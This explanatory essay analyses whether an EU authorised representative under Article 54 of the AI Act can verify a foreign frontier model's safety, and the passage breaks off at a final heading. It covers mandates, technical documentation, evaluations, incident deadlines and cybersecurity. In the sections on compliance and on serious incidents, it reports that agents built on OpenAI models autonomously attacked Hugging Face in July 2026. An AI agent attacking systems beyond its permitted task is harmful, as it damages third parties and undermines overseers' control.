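# Can a local representative verify the safety of a foreign frontier AI model?

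## Why foreign AI providers need a representative in the EU

An authorised representative is a person or firm based in the EU that a non-EU company appoints to deal with European authorities on its behalf. EU law uses this arrangement for many kinds of physical goods. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies it to companies that develop large AI models and requires their representatives to verify that the company has met its obligations, including safety obligations for the most capable models.

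Most of these models come from the United States and China. The representative usually has no access to the model's weights (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does), its training records or the systems the company uses to test it. Can a representative without this access verify that the model is safe, and if not, what can they verify?

### Models, providers and the AI Office

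A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term is loose, and the AI Act uses two categories of its own. One is the *general-purpose AI model*, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for such models gives a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The category can still exclude a model above this threshold that is too narrow, or include a versatile one below it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

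The other category is the general-purpose AI model *with systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models. Recital 110 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. A processor that performed a million billion operations per second would take about 317 years to do that many, so developers train such models on many thousands of processors at once.

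A provider above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Usually, though, the process starts with the company, which must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The safety duties are therefore usually triggered by the developer's own count of operations.

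The *provider* is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, wherever its offices are. A model reaches the EU market when it first becomes available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service, inside another product or through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

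The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these providers. Days before enforcement began, its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, a small team for the number of models involved, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a list of the training-data summaries that the Act requires providers to publish. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI) listed 80 summaries. The providers on the list include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, and ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and MiniMax from China. Europe has a fair number of entries too, but many of them are small or national-language models. Mistral AI in Paris is the best-known European competitor to the American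 and Chinese companies.

### Why the law wants someone inside the Union

EU authorities cannot easily make a company in Palo Alto or Shanghai answer their letters. Physical goods usually pass through an importer, whom an inspector can visit, but an AI provider can serve a customer in Lyon from a data centre in Texas with no European firm in between.

Recital 82 of the Act addresses this problem. (Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that guide its reading but create no duties of their own.) In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 82*, the aim is that somebody established in the Union can "under all circumstances" give the authorities the information they need about compliance. The recital also mentions the different ways digital products reach the market and a "level playing field". For example, the authorities can reach Mistral because it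 is in Paris, but they could not reach a foreign competitor without a representative.

The recital concerns AI *systems*, mainly those the Act calls high-risk, such as certain products used in hiring or medicine. A separate article extends the requirement for a representative to general-purpose models. The recital describes a contact person who can supply information and who plays "a pivotal role in ensuring the compliance" of high-risk systems. It contains nothing about the representative examining the product.

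A foreign provider does not need a representative if it releases its model under a genuinely free and open-source licence and makes the weights and the information on architecture and use public. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so releasing a frontier model openly does not remove the duty to appoint a representative.

### Who takes the job

The provider appoints its representative through a *mandate*, a written document that sets the representative's tasks. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, describes two kinds of candidate. The provider can use a subsidiary or affiliate in the EU, which makes for close collaboration, or hire a professional services firm. In practice, these firms include law firms and companies that sell representation as an ongoing service, often to many clients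 at once.

The guide warns against treating the post as a "mailbox" and says the representative should understand both the law and the technical side of the model. It also advises representatives to get a contractual promise of access to the information and documents they need. This is sensible because an outside firm starts with only what its client gives it.

Prighter, one of the commercial services, says it keeps AI companies' documentation "audit-ready", handles registrations, answers regulators' requests and makes sure that the client "always presents a professional and compliant front to regulators". It does not list testing the client's model among its services. Unlike a commercial service, a subsidiary may be able to call the engineers, but it belongs to the company whose compliance it is supposed to verify.

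Appointments of representatives are partly public, because the Commission's template for the training-data summary has a field for the representative's name. But the four summaries described here each list an Irish company as the provider, and none gives a representative's name in that field. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists OpenAI Ireland Ltd, in Dublin, and marks the field "Not applicable (provider established in the Union)". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and also marks the field "Not applicable". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists Google Ireland Limited for the Gemini 3 Pro models and leaves the field blank. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark, lists Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and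 fills the field with a link to a help page.

Four of the leading American developers name no representative and say they need none, because their European subsidiary is itself the provider. This goes a step further than Stephenson Harwood's guide suggested. The Commission's definition leaves room for it, since a provider may be a company that has someone else develop a model. But neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's explains how the Dublin company became the provider of a model that the public associates with its American parent.

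The arrangement helps the authorities because the Irish company owes the provider's duties directly. It probably helps less with the problem of evidence. Someone in Dublin who has to vouch for a model that colleagues in California trained needs the same records, test results and access as a representative would, and the two summaries don't show that the Irish companies have them. There is also no separate person whose job is to check.

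Two other developers have named representatives. SpaceXAI, until recently xAI, lists itself as the provider of its Grok models, with an address in Palo Alto. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names "EDSR", at an office address in Tallinn, as the representative, without explaining what kind of organization EDSR is. The Chinese developer MiniMax (2026) names Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., whose name suggests it is Singaporean, as the provider of its M3 model and Prighter GmbH as the representative. If the engineers who trained M3 work for neither, their claims pass through two companies before reaching the AI Office.

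It is less clear whether DeepSeek has appointed a representative. The model card for its V4 models names the provider only as "DeepSeek AI" and lists no representative in its general information (DeepSeek, 2026). However, a model card, unlike the training-data summary, has no set field for a representative.

The AI Office does seem to care whether providers appoint a representative. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they show it expects providers to have appointed one by now. Mätzler founded Prighter, so he has first-hand knowledge of these requests and a commercial interest in reading them that way.

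### What "verify" can mean

Article 54 of the Act, which sets the representative's tasks, uses "verify" for checking both the provider's paperwork and whether the provider has met the duties behind it. In ordinary use, "verify" can mean at least three different things, which need very different evidence.

The least demanding check is whether a document exists. The representative asks for the technical documentation, which covers the model's design, training and testing, and confirms that there is one. Outsiders struggle to do even this. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search for public summaries of training content in January 2026 found five. The AI Accountability Lab's later list has 80. It also has 46 models for which the researchers could not find a summary, though their preliminary analysis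 is that the Act requires one. Some of these summaries may exist but be hard to find, since the researchers describe finding the documents as the hardest part of the work. A representative has an advantage over outside researchers because it can ask the provider directly.

It takes more work to verify that the documents are *complete and consistent*, meaning that they cover what the law requires and agree with one another. Blankvoort and colleagues built a framework of 242 measures for judging a single type of document, the training-data summary. The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries with it, and gave GPT-6 Astra's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades don't measure how well the model behaves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by an AI safety centre at the research institute Simula, similarly examines safety reporting. It compares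 Anthropic's published safety report on the two models with four of its earlier reports and with some from OpenAI and Google, and did not set out to evaluate the models.

A careful reader can catch real mistakes this way. SpaceXAI's summary for Grok has a table of the types of data in the training set, where the box for "other" (anything besides text, images, audio and video) is empty. On the next page, in the part on private datasets from third parties, the same box is ticked. The two entries cannot both be right. The mistake is probably harmless, but it shows the method's limit, because the reader cannot tell from the document which entry is wrong.

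Verifying a model's safety requires checking that what the documents say is true. How hard this is depends on the statement. OpenAI writes that its web crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone on a website. Any site owner can check this against their server logs. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra's training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words), but nobody can check that figure without the company's records. Statements about safety also tend to be hard to check without the provider's records. If a provider reports that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found that it helped little, a sceptic would want to know which version it tested, how hard the testers tried and whether they left out any results.

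A *document check* is a review of the provider's documents without any test of the model. It can establish that the documents exist and that they are complete and consistent. It can establish that a claim in them is true only if the reviewer has an independent fact to compare it with.

### Compliance and safety

The model might still be unsafe even if a representative could do all of this and confirmed that every statement in the file is true and that the provider has met every duty.

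The European Commission lists extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties requires the provider to guarantee that the model is safe. A provider could test its model for dangerous abilities with the best methods available, find none, document everything honestly and release it. If users then find a way to draw out an ability that the tests missed, the model was unsafe all along, but the provider may have broken no rule.

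A company can only mitigate a risk that it has found, and complying with the Act's other duties does not seem to rule out serious incidents, since the Act also requires providers to report them. The more strictly the AI Office reads "mitigate", the closer compliance comes to safety. On a strict reading, a provider whose safeguards fail has not mitigated the risk. Stan reported that an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, days before enforcement began. The hack is strong evidence of a safety problem, but it does not establish whether OpenAI had breached any duty under the Act.

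A developer can also break the law without making its model more dangerous, for example by forgetting to publish a summary of its training data.

Verifying that a model complies with the law establishes that it is safe only if the tests and safeguards that satisfy the law are good enough to catch the dangers that matter. Whether they are is a technical question about each model, and a representative could confirm that the provider has met every duty in the Act without answering it.

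## What the law asks the representative to verify

Article 54 of the AI Act sets out the representative's job in six short paragraphs. The EU amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this article. Its wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is the same as in the 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the Act. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lists no changes to Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties that the representative has to check.

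### The six paragraphs

Under paragraph 1, a provider outside the EU must appoint its representative by written mandate before it places the model on the EU market. The article sets no deadline for the representative to verify anything and gives the representative no power to hold back a release. A provider could therefore release the model the day after signing the mandate. Some duties, such as keeping the documentation up to date and reporting serious incidents, continue after release, so a check on release day could not cover them.

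Paragraph 2 is a single sentence. The provider must "enable" the representative to perform the tasks in the mandate.

Paragraph 3 lists four tasks that every mandate has to cover. The representative must have the power to:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its obligations under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation, and the provider's contact details, available to the authorities for ten years after the model enters the market;
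- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, all the information and documents it needs to see that the provider complies;
- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities, again on a reasoned request, in any action they take over the model, including when other companies have built it into their own AI systems.

The Act imposes the duty to verify indirectly. It requires the mandate to include verification, and it requires the representative to perform the tasks in the mandate. If a mandate left verification out, the provider would be in breach, but it is less clear whether the representative would be.

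Paragraph 4 lets the authorities contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, so the AI Office can send questions about Grok to the representative in Tallinn without writing to the provider in Palo Alto. Under paragraph 5, a representative with reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Paragraph 6 exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from appointing a representative. Article 53 also frees them from preparing the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If such a provider is foreign, no representative has to check the policy or the summary.

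If an openly released model has systemic risk, the representative can download the weights and test the model without the provider's permission, although the training records and internal test results stay with the provider. The representative should be appointed before the model's release, but the Commission may designate an open model only afterwards, and Article 54 has no grace period for this case.

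### "Drawn up" and "fulfilled"

The representative must verify that the technical documentation has "been drawn up" and that the obligations under Articles 53 and 55 have "been fulfilled".

The first half requires the representative to check that the documentation exists. EU law on medical devices also uses the phrase "drawn up" for representatives, and the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Authorised Representatives* (2022) explains that the representative "checks the existence of such documents". The Group consists of officials from all the member states. Its guidance is not binding and concerns a different law, but this is the natural reading of "drawn up", and nothing in Article 54 suggests another reading.

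Whether a duty has been "fulfilled" depends on what the provider actually did. Some duties are still easy to check, such as publishing the training-data summary. The duties for models with systemic risk are much harder to check, partly because their wording calls for judgement. The provider must evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

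The representative would have to know when the provider's engineers first noticed an incident to verify that the report came without undue delay. Verifying the cybersecurity duty would require knowing how well the provider protects data centres on another continent. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to confirm that it had done so, the representative would need its own view of which risks the model poses, which is close to judging the model itself.

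The representative also cannot end its checks once it sees that the provider has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of July 2025 that providers can use to show that they meet their duties. Under Recital 41 of the EU's amending law, such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the authorities do not have to assume that a provider complies because it follows the Code. Compliance with European harmonised standards does carry that presumption, for the duties the standards cover.

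### The lighter task for high-risk systems

Article 22, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22 Authorised Representatives of Providers of High-Risk AI Systems*, contains the equivalent rules for high-risk AI systems. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and a declaration of conformity, which is the provider's statement that the system meets the rules, and has carried out an "appropriate" conformity assessment, a set procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The word "appropriate" leaves some room for judgement, since the provider might have followed the wrong procedure for its kind of system. But the representative does not have to confirm that the assessment reached the correct conclusion.

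| | High-risk AI systems (Article 22) | General-purpose AI models (Article 54) |
|---|---|---|
| What the representative verifies | The declaration and the documentation exist, and the provider has carried out an appropriate conformity assessment | The documentation exists, and the provider has fulfilled all its obligations under Article 53 and, where there is systemic risk, Article 55 |
| What it keeps for ten years | Contact details, declaration, documentation and any certificate | Contact details and documentation |
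| What it supplies on request | Information showing conformity, including the system's automatic logs if the provider controls them | Information showing compliance with the chapter on general-purpose models |
| Registration | Where it applies, registers the system or checks the provider's entry | None |
| When the rules apply | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system | Since August 2025 |

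The representative for a high-risk system can therefore rely on earlier work, though that work is often not independent. According to recital 43 of the amending law, biometric systems are currently the only systems among the Act's listed high-risk uses that concern outside assessment bodies. For the other listed uses, the representative relies on the provider's own assessment, but the provider has had to follow a set procedure and sign the result.

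A general-purpose model has no such procedure, declaration or certificate, and the law elsewhere offers little to replace them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only two binding provisions apply to the company that built the model, one of them the evaluation duty in Article 55. Across the sample, the parties being evaluated usually evaluate themselves. The study also lists a pre-market assessment that the AI Office performs itself, but it covers AI systems built on general-purpose models, not the models themselves.

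### What the text leaves out

Article 54 sets no standard for verification. A representative could read the provider's evaluation report, ask for the raw results or hire experts to repeat the tests, and could call any of these "verifying". It also does not have to record what it did. The Medical Device Coordination Group expects representatives for medical devices to be able to show an inspector internal records of their checks. The AI Office might be able to require the same, because it can ask for information that demonstrates compliance with the chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Article 54.

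The only qualification the AI Act sets for a representative is being established in the EU. Under the medical device rules, a representative must always have access to someone with regulatory expertise, and this person cannot also hold the equivalent post at the foreign manufacturer. Article 54 of the AI Act has no such requirement, and the Act allows an individual to be a representative, so a sole practitioner with no technical training could legally represent the developer of a frontier model.

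The Act also doesn't require the representative to be independent of the provider, and its definition of the role suggests the opposite. Article 3 describes someone who performs the provider's obligations "on its behalf". Device law lists obligations that a manufacturer cannot delegate to its representative, although the representative may help with them. Article 54 has no such list. Prighter tells prospective clients that it "manages your obligations under the AI Act", and a firm that fully managed a provider's obligations would be verifying its own work.

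Finally, the representative has no express right to inspect the model, the provider's records or its premises.

### How far "enable" can stretch

The provider's duty to "enable" its representative is the best candidate for filling these gaps. The mandate must include verifying that the provider has fulfilled Article 55, and the provider must enable the representative to perform the tasks in the mandate. The representative cannot verify that an evaluation met the state of the art without seeing how the provider did it and what it found, so the provider must share its methods and results.

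This argument seems sound for documents. Device law is more explicit and requires the manufacturer to keep the necessary documents "permanently available" to its representative. The Medical Device Coordination Group takes this to mean constant access to the latest versions, for example through shared storage. Article 54 lacks the phrase, but a representative can hardly do what the mandate requires with a copy that is two versions old.

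The argument is weaker for access to the model. How much access the representative needs depends on how thorough its verification has to be, which the Act does not specify. If reading the evaluation report counts as verifying, the provider has done its part by sending the report, but if the representative has to confirm the results, it needs to run tests. The representative can be entitled under the word "enable" to the means to meet a standard of verification, but only after someone sets that standard.

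The lawmakers also wrote an explicit access right in Article 25, which covers cases where one company takes over from another as the provider of an AI system, for instance by turning it into a high-risk system. Since July 2026, the article has listed what the first company must give the second, including "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The same amending law left the word "enable" unchanged. A provider's lawyer would argue that this difference is deliberate. But it may not be, because the two companies in Article 25 may have no contract with each other, while a provider and its representative always have a mandate in which they can agree on access.

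Device law also gives the provider's lawyer some support. When an authority in the representative's country requests a sample of a device or access to one, the representative passes the request to the manufacturer and verifies that the authority receives the sample or access. The guidance doesn't describe any right for the representative to examine the device.

Recital 41 of the amending law cites Article 54(2), where the word "enable" appears, but doesn't explain the word. The sentence is about providers relying on codes of practice, so the drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2). Osborne Clarke's edition still has a footnote at the "enable" paragraph that refers readers to this recital, which contains nothing about representatives.

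### What a mandate would have to contain

Much therefore depends on how the two parties write the mandate. Stephenson Harwood advises that a simple appointment letter would satisfy the Act, but recommends a separate services agreement to cover responsibilities, liability, pay and termination. A good reason to put the terms on access in the mandate itself is that the provider's duty under the Act covers the tasks "specified in the mandate". The more precisely the mandate describes a check, the harder it is for the provider to refuse what the check needs. The AI Office can also demand a copy of the mandate, while Article 54 does not mention a services agreement.

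A mandate that took "fulfilled" seriously would need at least:

- a list of checks for each duty in Articles 53 and 55, and of the events that call for a new check, such as a new version of the model or a serious incident;
- continuous access to the current technical documentation and the records behind it, including complete test results, incident logs and security audits;
- access to the version of the model that customers use, and a way to request more, such as a supervised session with the provider's internal systems;
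- named engineers who have to answer questions within a fixed time;
- enough notice of a release for the representative to finish its first round of checks;
- technically qualified staff at the representative, or a budget for outside experts;
- a written record of each check, which the representative may give to the AI Office.

Stephenson Harwood recommends written terms on expertise, training and access to information. The other items follow from what Article 54 leaves out.

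Providers will want strict confidentiality in return, which is reasonable because a commercial representative may work for several competing developers. Articles 53 and 55 each end with a clause protecting trade secrets, but Article 54 does not. Stephenson Harwood suggests terms on confidentiality and intellectual property, and possibly a non-compete clause. Any such terms need an exception for what the representative must tell the AI Office, or the contract would interfere with the tasks the Act requires it to include.

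The Act entitles only the AI Office to a copy of the mandate, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether any existing mandate looks like this.

### Two readings of the role

The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, writes that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Article 54 seems a fair example, though he does not mention it.

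Several law firms read the verification duty literally. Friedl, writing for Taylor Wessing, explains that the representative must be able to verify compliance with duties such as model evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which "can demand access to a wide range of internal documents". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) likewise states that the representative must verify that the provider has complied with "all of its other obligations".

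Other descriptions overstate the duty. Stephenson Harwood describes a duty to "step into the position of the provider to ensure its compliance", and the summary of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the representative as responsible for ensuring that the model "meets all EU regulations". Article 54 uses the word "verify" rather than "ensure", and the representative has to verify only the duties in two articles of one law.

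The argument for the wide reading is based on the wording. The lawmakers used both "drawn up" and "fulfilled" in the same sentence, and set a narrower task in Article 22. If "fulfilled" also meant only that some document exists, the second half of the sentence would add very little.

On the narrow reading, the representative in effect keeps documents and serves as a contact point. Three of its four tasks consist of holding information, passing it on and cooperating with the authorities. It acts for the provider, and the Act gives it no inspection powers. The phrase "pivotal role" in recital 82 gives the wide reading little support, because it describes representatives for high-risk systems, whose verification task is lighter. The Medical Device Coordination Group uses the same phrase about representatives for devices, in the guidance that treats "drawn up" as a check that the documents exist.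 Models have no conformity assessment, so the drafters had no declaration or certificate to refer to. That may partly explain why they referred to the duties instead and used the word "fulfilled".

Commercial representatives describe their work in terms closer to the narrow reading. EDPO, a Brussels firm, calls itself the client's "official point of contact" and offers to store compliance documents for ten years. Its sign-up process consists of a consultation, the appointment and continuing support with the authorities. EDPO also tells clients that they remain responsible for the compliance of their documentation and models, which is true on either reading. It lists verifying that the provider has met its obligations among a representative's legal tasks, but its description of the service includes no step for doing this. *Article 54*, from GDPRLocal, another firm in the business, does list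 verifying compliance among the key responsibilities. These are sales pages, and the contracts may provide for more.

Although the wide reading fits the words of Article 54 better, the narrow one fits the representative's powers. A representative could reasonably settle in between and obtain, for each duty, the document in which the provider shows that it did the work, such as the evaluation report, the incident log or the security audit. The word "enable" probably entitles the representative to those documents. This goes well beyond keeping an archive, but it is still a document check, and the provider writes most of the documents.

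## What the provider's documents can prove

The technical documentation is the only file on the model that Article 54 names, and it covers little more than one of the four safety duties. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, lists the required contents. Every provider must describe the model's purpose, architecture and size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluations and their results, its adversarial testing, any fine-tuning (further training that adjusts how a model behaves) and the architecture of the wider system. The annex doesn't cover incidents or cybersecurity, so a representative who holds only this file cannot check those duties.

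The Code of Practice fills most of the gap for providers that sign it. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires three more kinds of document. A *safety framework* describes how the provider manages systemic risk across its models. A *Model Report* applies the framework to one model and explains why the provider considers the risk acceptable. *Incident reports* describe serious incidents and the provider's response. Signatories send all of these to the AI Office. The chapter does not mention authorised representatives, so a representative has to obtain the documents through the mandate.

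A provider that has not signed the Code may have no Model Report. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and its representative has to work out which document covers which duty. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance either, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

For each duty, the table lists the document that should show compliance, the faults a reader could find in it, and the evidence that would settle whether the provider's account is true.

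| Duty | Document | What a document check can catch | What it would take to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, with adversarial testing (Article 55) | Annex XI file, Model Report | Undefined comparisons, results for the wrong version, tests that have disappeared since the last report | Complete test records and a repeat of the key tests |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Safety framework, Model Report | Vague thresholds, scores above a threshold, promised safeguards that the report omits | Attacks on the safeguards and records of how often they fail in use |
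| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Incident log, incident reports | Late reports, publicly known incidents missing from the log | Internal alerts and messages that show who knew what, and when |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure (Article 55) | Model Report, outside security reviews | Measures skipped without a reason, old or narrow reviews | Attempted break-ins and inspection of systems and sites |
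| Keep technical documentation (Article 53) | Annex XI file | Missing items, figures that contradict one another | Training logs and computing bills |
| Inform companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Annex XII information | Missing items, conflicts with the Annex XI file | Tests of the stated abilities and limits |
| Have a copyright policy (Article 53) | The policy | No policy, or no method for respecting opt-outs | Crawler logs and the training data |
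| Publish a training-data summary (Article 53) | The summary | No summary, or entries that conflict | The training data |

### Model evaluation

The Model Report must contain all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the provider describes the tasks, how it scored them and, where it makes sense, how the scores compare with those of humans. It also describes its *elicitation*, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can. A low score on a weapons test may only mean that the model refused to answer or a software bug cut it off. The Code therefore requires elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage.

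A careful reader can find faults in such a report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, describes reports that place a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were, and found that some reports lack human comparisons altogether. The reader can compare the tests with those in the provider's previous report, as Simula did with Anthropic's published reports, and ask about any that have disappeared. Version names and release dates are public, so the reader can also check that the provider tested the model it is selling. A signatory must update the Model Report before it releases a deliberate change that undermines its case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it must normally send the AI Office an update at least every six months.

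The provider must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to see what the test looks like and whether the model kept refusing, but too few to check a rate. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, five random samples would contain no dangerous answer about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90), and it would take about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the Code doesn't give the representative that right. The representative also has to trust that the provider chose the five at random.

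The representative can also ask outside evaluators. A signatory to the Code must have independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already met certain conditions, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. They should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases.

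The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the provider chose them or why it used none. A representative can check that an evaluator exists, that its dates and model version match the provider's, and that it did not have to finish in a week. The representative can also ask the evaluator directly, though confidentiality terms may limit the answer. The report may omit details of the evaluator's access, because the Code lets the provider arrange for the evaluator to send them directly to the AI Office.

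A reader of the provider's documents cannot detect a test that the provider ran but left out. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that safety reporting also leaves out decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose them as decisions. The second claim seems slightly too strong for signatories, who must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. But they don't have to compile these records until the Office asks, so there might be no file for a representative to request.

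### Assessing and reducing risks

Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Its safety framework normally has to define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Model Report explains why the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for mistakes in the tests, and lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this reasoning.

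The representative can compare the score in the Model Report with the threshold in the framework and, if the score is higher, look for the safeguards the provider promised at that level. This check only works if the threshold is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that all twelve companies studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

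xAI, now SpaceXAI, shows why old versions matter. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final framework, from August 2025, no longer had these thresholds. Someone who reads both versions can see the problem, but someone with only the final version has nothing to compare Grok 4's results with. The Code requires signatories to keep a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed, and a representative should ask for it.

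The framework must also set out who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for this. For a large company, one safe way to comply includes having an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. A representative can check this against the company's public list of executives. It is harder to tell whether that executive can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

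The provider's documents offer the least evidence on whether its safeguards work. The representative would want to know how often attackers have got past them and how the provider responded. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to biological risks. It also finds that providers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A commercial representative serving several AI developers might be well placed to notice such differences, but its confidentiality terms would probably stop it from using one client's documents to question another.

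### Serious incidents

The Code sets deadlines for the reports that Article 55 requires "without undue delay". They run from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as to someone's health or to property. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has also published a reporting template, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which makes blank fields easy to spot.

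Public dates let someone reconstruct the sequence of disclosures about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were responsible. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

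OpenAI must have known of its models' involvement by 21 July, so under the Code's timetable a first report dated after 26 July would have been late. A report dated 25 July might have been late too. For example, if staff had traced the attack to OpenAI's models on 17 July, the deadline would have been 22 July. Verifying when OpenAI became aware would require internal messages or alerts, because the provider itself supplies that date in the incident report.

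This was an easy case, because the victim was another technology company that noticed the breach and announced it. If a model had misbehaved inside the provider's own systems, there might be no outside record. An empty incident log could mean that nothing has happened or that nobody was looking. Bastians and Herbosch also argue that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable, in which case a representative could discover that the log omits one without showing that the provider had broken a reporting rule.

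### Cybersecurity

A signatory has to state which attackers its security should withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The Model Report then describes the measures that meet this goal. The safety chapter lists many, including encryption, a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, background checks for staff with access, and a review at least every six months of who needs that access. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another if it justifies the choice.

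The representative can check the provider's documents and ask about gaps. If it asks for the date of the last access review and the answer is eight months ago, it has found a fault. But even a perfect register of devices does not rule out a copy of the weights on an unregistered device. To rule that out, someone would have to search the company's systems, and preferably try to break into them.

An outside security review is probably the best document available, because the provider did not write it. The representative should check what the reviewers covered, since a review of the office network shows little about the security of weights kept in a data centre that nobody examined. There may be no such review, because the Code requires regular outside reviews where the provider's own expertise is inadequate, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

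### Article 53 and the training figures

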